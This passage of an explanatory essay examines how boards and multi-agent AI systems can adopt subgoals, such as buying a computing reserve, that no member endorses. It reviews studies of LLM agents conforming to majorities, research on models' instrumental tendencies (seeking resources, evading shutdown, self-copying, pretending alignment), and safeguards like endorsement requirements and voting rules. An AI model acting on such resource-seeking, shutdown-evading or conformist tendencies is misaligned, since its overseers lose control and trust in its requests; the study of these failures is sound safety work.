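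All nine models were correct less often in public than in private. Among the Gemini models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest drop, from 79 to 66 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 77 to 29 percent. In 47 percent of the scenarios with Qwen, at least three of the four agents were right in private and at most one was right in public. The groups therefore often reached decisions that most, and sometimes all, of their members had rejected when they judged alone.

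The agents were also often mistaken about what the others thought, which may have contributed to these failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged what most of the other agents had privately decided 77 percent of the time. Its accuracy hardly fell when the comments were neutral, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. When the agents learned one another's actual private decisions, most of those that had gone wrong returned to the right answer. The share ranged from 62 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 100 percent for Mistral Small. Sharing answers wouldn't help the goal-setter and the planner in the same way, because each would still hold a premise that the other rejects.

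Copies of one model can also hold one another in a position that the model doesn't favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one of 50 copies, told it what all the others supported, and asked which of two opinions it supported. They measured the balance of opinion as m, which is 1 if all the agents support the first opinion and −1 if all support the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

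P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where h is the model's leaning towards the first opinion and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. If β is large and h is small, a population that starts on the wrong side can stay there. On one contested pair of opinions, copies of Gemma 3 27B settled on the first when they started evenly divided. But when 45 of the 50 started with the second opinion, nearly every run ended with the second. The nine models and 100 pairs of opinions gave mixed results. More than 60 percent of the pairs could trap Gemma in this way, about 30 percent could trap ChatGPT, and a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels didn't trap Gemma at all.

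Discussion can change the members' judgments as well as the group's. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds and rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, groups gave higher ratings than single copies did. The pooled effect for six models was 0.59 on a log-odds scale, so discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80 percent. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. If discussion really leads a component to accept a purchase, the component endorses that purchase, even if it would have refused beforehand. An investigator who compares the group's decision only with the components' original answers would miss that endorsement.

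### Whether models seek resources as a means

A planner might also overstate the need for computing capacity because its training made it tend to request resources. The request would then come from the planner's own tendency, and the planner would probably make it even if it worked alone.

The results of tests for such tendencies depend heavily on when and how researchers test. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in which another model judges whether the answers show the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. After the model had learned from example answers, 25 percent of its responses showed this kind of reasoning. The share rose to 38 percent after training on preferences between answers, peaked at 46 percent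 early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded solutions that a program could check, and was 12 percent in the final model. In a preliminary comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model, the share also fell, from 36 to 22 percent.

We can't infer much about the institute's planner from these figures. The six kinds of task cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception, but not acquiring resources as such. They also test what a single model says, which need not reflect any lasting goal. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 69 percent of the answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. But given a fall of this size within one training run, an investigator can't assume that the tendency is fixed. They have to measure how readily the planner requests capacity in the version the institute is using.

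### How to test a system

The following procedure is a proposal based on the theory and the methods of these experiments. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure.

1. Record each premise and its source. For every request for resources, save the end, the means-end belief and any judgment about cost, along with the component that supplied each one and the instructions and documents it had at the time. In a system like Cursor's, where each cycle starts afresh, this material may otherwise be gone by the time anyone asks.

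2. Check that the recorded premises produced the request. Replace the planner's output with "the existing machines are enough" and run the last step again. If the writer still requests the reserve, the log doesn't explain the request.

3. Put the whole question to every component separately, with its original documents. Ask whether the system should secure the reserve, taking everything into account, and then ask about each premise. Leave out the instruction to carry out the plan, and don't reveal the other components' answers.

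4. Give every component the same information and ask again. This means all the documents, including the prices, and not just the other components' conclusions.

5. Repeat with varied wording. Ask whether the system should do without the reserve as well as whether it should secure it, change the order of the questions, and describe the purchase both as a proposal and as a plan that someone has already approved.

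The third step has to come before the components exchange views. *POIROT* (2026) studied agents that had to name the component responsible for a system's failure. An agent working alone usually named the right one. After reading the other agents' assessments, it kept its own answer and added theirs, so a component that hadn't caused the failure could get as many votes as the one that had. Each agent's answer was still partly right, so no single vote revealed the conformity. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* offers a way to keep asking agents for their own views during a discussion. In every round, each agent gives a public answer and a private one that the other agents never see.

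Repeating a question is easier with AI components than with directors, because an investigator can restore the planner's documents and ask it the same question 60 times without it remembering its earlier answers. If it refuses the purchase 20 times out of 20, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Sixty refusals out of 60 lower that limit to about 5 percent. This calculation treats the answers as independent draws, so the investigator should vary the wording and not only repeat the same prompt. A component whose answer changes with the wording, as people's did in Bonnefon's experiments, has no stable view to count.

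The answers should then make it possible to tell a combination of premises from other failures.

| What the test finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All the components accept the recorded premises but reject the purchase for the same unrecorded reason | The system left out a premise |
| One component supplied a false premise and drops it after seeing the evidence | An error by that component |
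| The request remains after the investigator reverses a premise | The writer's own tendency, or an input missing from the log |
| Components reject the purchase alone but support it after reading hints about the others' views | Conformity |
| Each premise has a component that accepts it, but no component accepts them all | An unendorsed subgoal from combined premises |

A case can fit more than one row. For instance, if the planner's estimate is wrong, the system has both an error and a subgoal that no component endorses. Correcting the estimate will remove the request but won't change how the system combines its premises, so a later estimate, whether right or wrong, could produce another subgoal that no component endorses.

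## Choosing a safeguard and weighing its cost

A group that can adopt a subgoal no member endorses doesn't necessarily need a safeguard against doing so, because every safeguard has drawbacks and the members are sometimes wrong to reject the subgoal. The first question is therefore whether their unanimous rejection should prevail.

### Whether unanimous rejection should prevail

Nehring's answer depends on what the members have at stake. The two investors who each gave their project a 9 percent chance of success will share its profits and losses. If they have already told each other everything they know, anyone who insists that the averaged figure of 25 percent is right is telling both of them that their beliefs are wrong. Nehring considers this paternalistic, because rational people may disagree even after sharing all their information, and people have a right to make mistakes with their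 own money. The case for respecting the investors' joint refusal is therefore strong.

Now suppose the same two people are trustees who invest for a child. They have no personal stake, so their preferences don't matter in themselves, and they have no right to make mistakes with the child's money. Their judgments matter only as information about what is best for the child. Nehring calls this shared responsibility, as opposed to shared self-interest, and thinks the group may then be right to overrule its members.

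This argument works best when evidence about one premise has no bearing on the others. In the table where each director objects to a different premise, all three premises pass by two to one and nobody endorses the purchase. The totals would be the same if A and B accepted all three premises and C rejected them all, but then two directors would endorse the purchase. If the directors are equally reliable and judge each question on its own evidence, the board has equally good grounds for the premises in both cases. Only the distribution of the objections differs, and Nehring argues that this shouldn't matter. There may be an exception if the directors aren't fully rational, because C's rejection of all three premises might show that C is a poor judge.

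Nehring accepts an odd consequence of the argument. A single trustee who puts the chance of success at 9 percent should not invest, but if a second trustee joins who also says 9 percent, for the opposite reasons, the two together should invest. As with the investors, though, 9 percent is the better figure if one of the trustees is probably right about everything.

A firm can fall on either side of Nehring's distinction. The three workers who own their company would give up their own pay rise to reduce a danger to themselves, so the company should respect their joint refusal. Directors who manage a company for its shareholders are more like the trustees. Judges are the clearest case of shared responsibility, because they neither pay the damages nor receive them. If they also care about the findings on the premises, which can become precedents, overruling their shared view of the verdict may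 not go against what they want overall.

An AI system usually acts for outside principals (the people or organisation it works for), so a refusal by all its components is evidence about the purchase, not a preference the institute has to respect. The principals' view should count for more. If the directors understand the proposal and all reject it, the system shouldn't buy the reserve, even if every component endorses the purchase. If only the components reject it, the system should refer the request to the directors, along with the components' reasons.

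Nehring leaves open what to do in mixed cases, where members share a responsibility but also have a legitimate interest of their own. The institute's board may be such a case if B's climate project would use the machines.

### Asking about the purchase itself

The board could vote directly on the purchase, either as well as or instead of voting on the premises. If a majority must approve, the institute never buys a reserve that most of its directors reject. But if the board has also accepted the premises, its minutes may record inconsistent judgments, as in the discursive dilemma.

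If the group doesn't vote on the premises, its minutes contain no contradiction, but they also give no reasons for the decision. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, point out that a decision is easier to contest when the group has publicly accepted its premises. They also ask whether a direct vote makes it easier for members to act on private concerns, as B might by supporting the purchase for the sake of the climate model. However, a direct vote lets members block the conclusion without misreporting a premise.

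Under an endorsement requirement, the group still votes on the premises, but the purchase goes ahead only if at least one member, or some larger number, endorses it. Requiring one endorser rules out an unendorsed subgoal by definition, whether the group votes, splits authority or averages estimates. One endorser out of ten is weak support, but requiring more makes the rule more like a direct vote, with the same risk of contradiction.

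The requirement is easy to game. B could claim to want the machines for the vaccine, an organisation could appoint a director who endorses everything, and a developer could add a component that does the same. It helps to decide in advance who may endorse a purchase and to require their reasons for accepting each premise.

A veto, by contrast, lets one member stop a purchase rather than make it possible. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe recommend majority rule with a veto for groups that want to make a change only if it benefits some members and harms none. They argue that this rule protects minorities, as unanimity does, while making good use of what each member privately knows. It suits groups whose members have their own interests at stake better than it suits trustees, who share a responsibility but have no interests of their own for a veto to protect.

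If the directors reject the purchase, the board can also revise a premise, as in the straw-vote procedure that List and Pettit describe. This removes the contradiction but takes another round of discussion, and the board has to choose which premise to give up. The vote counts may not help it choose, since all three premises passed by the same margin. Only new evidence would justify dropping the estimate, but directors attached to the deadline will be tempted to blame the engineers even without it. In an AI system, revision is possible only if the planner can send its objection back to whoever set the end.

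### The maxmin rule

A group can also choose its answers on the premises and the conclusion together. Under the maxmin rule, it scores each consistent set of answers by the number of members who support the set's least-supported answer, then picks the set with the highest score. The rule never overrules a unanimous judgment, because any set that contradicts one scores zero, while each member's own set scores at least one.

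Nehring illustrates the drawback with seven judges. The defendant owes damages if and only if there was a duty to take care and the defendant was negligent. Judges VI and VII at first deny that there was a duty, then change their minds.

| | Duty, at first | Duty, after the change | Negligence | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges I and II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judges III and IV | No | No | Yes | No |
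| Judge V | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judges VI and VII | No | Yes | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

There are four consistent sets of answers.

| Duty, negligence, damages | Fewest supporters, at first | Fewest supporters, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Yes, No, No | 3 | 3 |
| No, Yes, No | 4 | 2 |
| No, No, No | 3 | 2 |

At first the court finds that there was no duty but that the defendant was negligent. After the change it finds a duty but no negligence, although no judge has changed their mind about negligence. Nehring thinks the new finding looks like an excuse for a verdict the court wanted anyway. That is a serious fault in a court, but it may be worth accepting in a group with a shared self-interest.

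Judges VI and VII, who never believed that the defendant was negligent, could also have obtained this finding by pretending to accept the duty. Such opportunities are hard to remove because, as Dietrich and List explain, if members may hold any consistent views, a rule is safe from misreporting only if the group's answer to each question depends on the votes on that question alone. The maxmin rule violates this condition in order to respect unanimity.

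For the three directors who each object to a different premise, the maxmin rule excludes the purchase but doesn't settle which premises the board should reject. The board could consistently decline the purchase in seven ways, by rejecting one premise, two or all three. All seven tie under the rule because the least popular answer in each has one supporter.

Other ways of choosing a whole set of answers don't always preserve a unanimous judgment. Suppose the board picks the set that minimises the largest number of disagreements with any one director. The set that accepts everything, including the purchase, disagrees with each director on two answers, and no consistent set does better. That set therefore ties for first place, even though every director rejects the purchase. Slavkovik gives an example in which a rule of this kind drops a judgment that every member shares.

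### Voting in sequence

Dietrich and List also study sequential rules, under which a group takes up questions one at a time. If earlier decisions settle a question, the group adopts the answer they imply, and otherwise it votes. This keeps the group consistent, but the result can depend on the order in which it takes up the questions.

In their example, a three-member government considers whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. If the government votes on the action last, it concludes that there are no weapons and doesn't act. If it votes on the weapons last, it decides to act and then infers that the weapons exist. Dietrich and List find this more disturbing, because a decision about what to do has determined a finding of fact.

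The same can happen with the directors' original table, where majorities accept the deadline and the estimate but reject the purchase.

| Order of questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Deadline, estimate, purchase | The institute buys the reserve |
| Purchase, deadline, estimate | It doesn't buy, and rejects the estimate |
| Purchase, estimate, deadline | It doesn't buy, and drops the deadline |

A chair who controls the order can therefore choose the result. The last order is probably the easiest to defend, because the board then gives up the premise it is free to change.

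In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) work out when sequential majority voting can overrule a unanimous judgment. It can't when there are two premises that must both hold, but with three or more, no fixed order of voting protects every unanimous judgment. Suppose the directors add "the cost is acceptable" to their original table, and all three accept it. If they vote on the purchase, the deadline and the estimate, in that order, they reject the purchase and accept the other two. They must then conclude that the cost is unacceptable, which none of them believes. Nehring and colleagues find that no fixed order protects every unanimous judgment when a group divides a budget among four or more claimants either, if the units of money are small enough.

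If the board cares only about the purchase, it can solve the problem by voting on the purchase before at least one of the premises, because the purchase then needs its own majority. But the purchase usually comes up last, months after the board adopts the deadline. The board could instead adopt the deadline on the condition that the directors approve any major purchase it turns out to require.

### When the members are wrong

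A safeguard can also block a purchase that the institute ought to make. Suppose the reserve is worth buying if it has at least an 80 percent chance of working, and the three directors initially put the chance at 50 percent. Each then runs an independent test that is right 70 percent of the time, and all three tests are favourable. Each director, knowing only one result, puts the chance at 70 percent and refuses to buy. Together, the three results raise it to about 93 percent, so all three would buy if they shared their results. Nehring mentions cases like this as a reason not to defer to unanimity while members still hold private information. The directors should therefore share their evidence before any direct vote or request for endorsement.

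Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how often each procedure reaches the right answer. In their model, a candidate deserves tenure only if both the teaching and the research are good enough. All voters are equally reliable on both questions, and they judge each one independently. The formulas also apply to the deadline and the estimate, if the deadline question has a right answer. The table gives the results for three directors when each premise is as likely to be true as false.

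| | Buys when it should | Refuses when it should | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors right 60% of the time, vote on premises | 42% | 81% | 71% |
| Directors right 60% of the time, direct vote | 30% | 88% | 73% |
| Directors right 80% of the time, vote on premises | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Directors right 80% of the time, direct vote | 70% | 95% | 89% |

The direct vote does better overall when the group is small, its members are not very reliable and the conclusion is unlikely to be true. This is because members can reach the right conclusion by mistake. For example, a director might wrongly doubt the estimate and so oppose a purchase that is in fact wrong because of the deadline. If the group also has to be right about both premises, voting on the premises is always better, because whenever a majority of members are right about both, a majority are right about each, but the reverse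 isn't always true.

As in List's calculations, it is rare in a large group that most members are each right about both premises, unless the members are quite reliable. With 101 members who are each right about each premise 60 percent of the time, separate votes on the premises approve a justified purchase about 96 percent of the time, but a direct vote on the purchase does so less than 1 percent of the time.

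These figures cover all purchases, including those that some directors endorse. The chance that all three premises are true has to be calculated separately for a purchase that nobody endorses because each director objects to a different premise. Suppose again that each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote, and that each director is right 80 percent of the time. A premise that passes two to one is then 80 percent likely to be true, so the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. The chance is 73 percent if the directors are right 90 percent of the time, and 22 percent if they are right 60 percent of the time.

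So the more reliable the members are, the more likely a safeguard is to block something worthwhile. Whether to accept that risk depends on whether it would be worse to block a good plan or to adopt a bad one. A board that can resell the machines might reasonably buy at 51 percent, but a board that has to borrow against its main building probably shouldn't. If the deadline is only a matter of what the directors want, there is no right answer about it, and these calculations can't justify overruling them.

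### Comparing the safeguards

The table sets the remedies above beside the higher thresholds, overlapping authority and changed averaging from the earlier cases.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the subgoal | Most members support it | The group may contradict its own premises | Supporters want it for unrelated reasons, or a large group refuses a justified subgoal |
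| At least one endorser | Somebody accepts the whole case | Somebody has to study every premise | The endorser is insincere or always agrees |
| Revising a premise | The group's positions are consistent | Another round of discussion | Members give up a sound estimate to keep the end |
| Maxmin rule | The group never overrules a unanimous answer | Votes on one premise can change another | Many sets of answers tie, or members misreport |
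| Sequential voting with a premise after the subgoal | The subgoal needs a majority | The group may have to infer its last answer | The chair picks the order to get a result |
| Higher thresholds for premises | At least one member accepts every premise | More questions stay open | Different people vote on different premises, or somebody splits a premise in two |
| Overlapping authority | A shared member accepts every premise, if none can pass without that member | Less specialisation, and one person can block everything | Others can outvote the shared members |
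| Geometric means without rescaling | The group's expected benefit is never above every member's | The group's figures aren't real probabilities | There are several routes to the end |

We can compare higher thresholds with an endorsement requirement using the purchase that all three directors reject for different reasons. Under the higher thresholds, each premise needs all three votes and none gets them, so the institute doesn't buy the reserve. But it also has no deadline and no official view on the machines or the cost, even though two of the three directors accept each premise. The climate project, which was relying on the engineering estimate, also has to wait.

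Under the endorsement requirement, after the three premises pass, the chair asks whether any member accepts all of them. If nobody does, the purchase stops, but the estimate stays on file and the board can discuss the deadline or look for a cheaper supplier. If A reads the engineering logs and is persuaded that the existing machines are too slow, A endorses the purchase and the institute can go ahead, even though B and C still object. A board that finds this too permissive can require two endorsers.

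The difference is larger when A alone decides the end and B alone decides the means-end belief. Raising the thresholds then has no effect, but the endorsement requirement still stops the purchase unless A or B accepts both premises. The requirement would work the same way for the goal-setter and the planner in the institute's AI system, but asking every component about every request would be slow and expensive. The institute could require endorsement only above a set spending level, and have a director rather than a component endorse the largest purchases.
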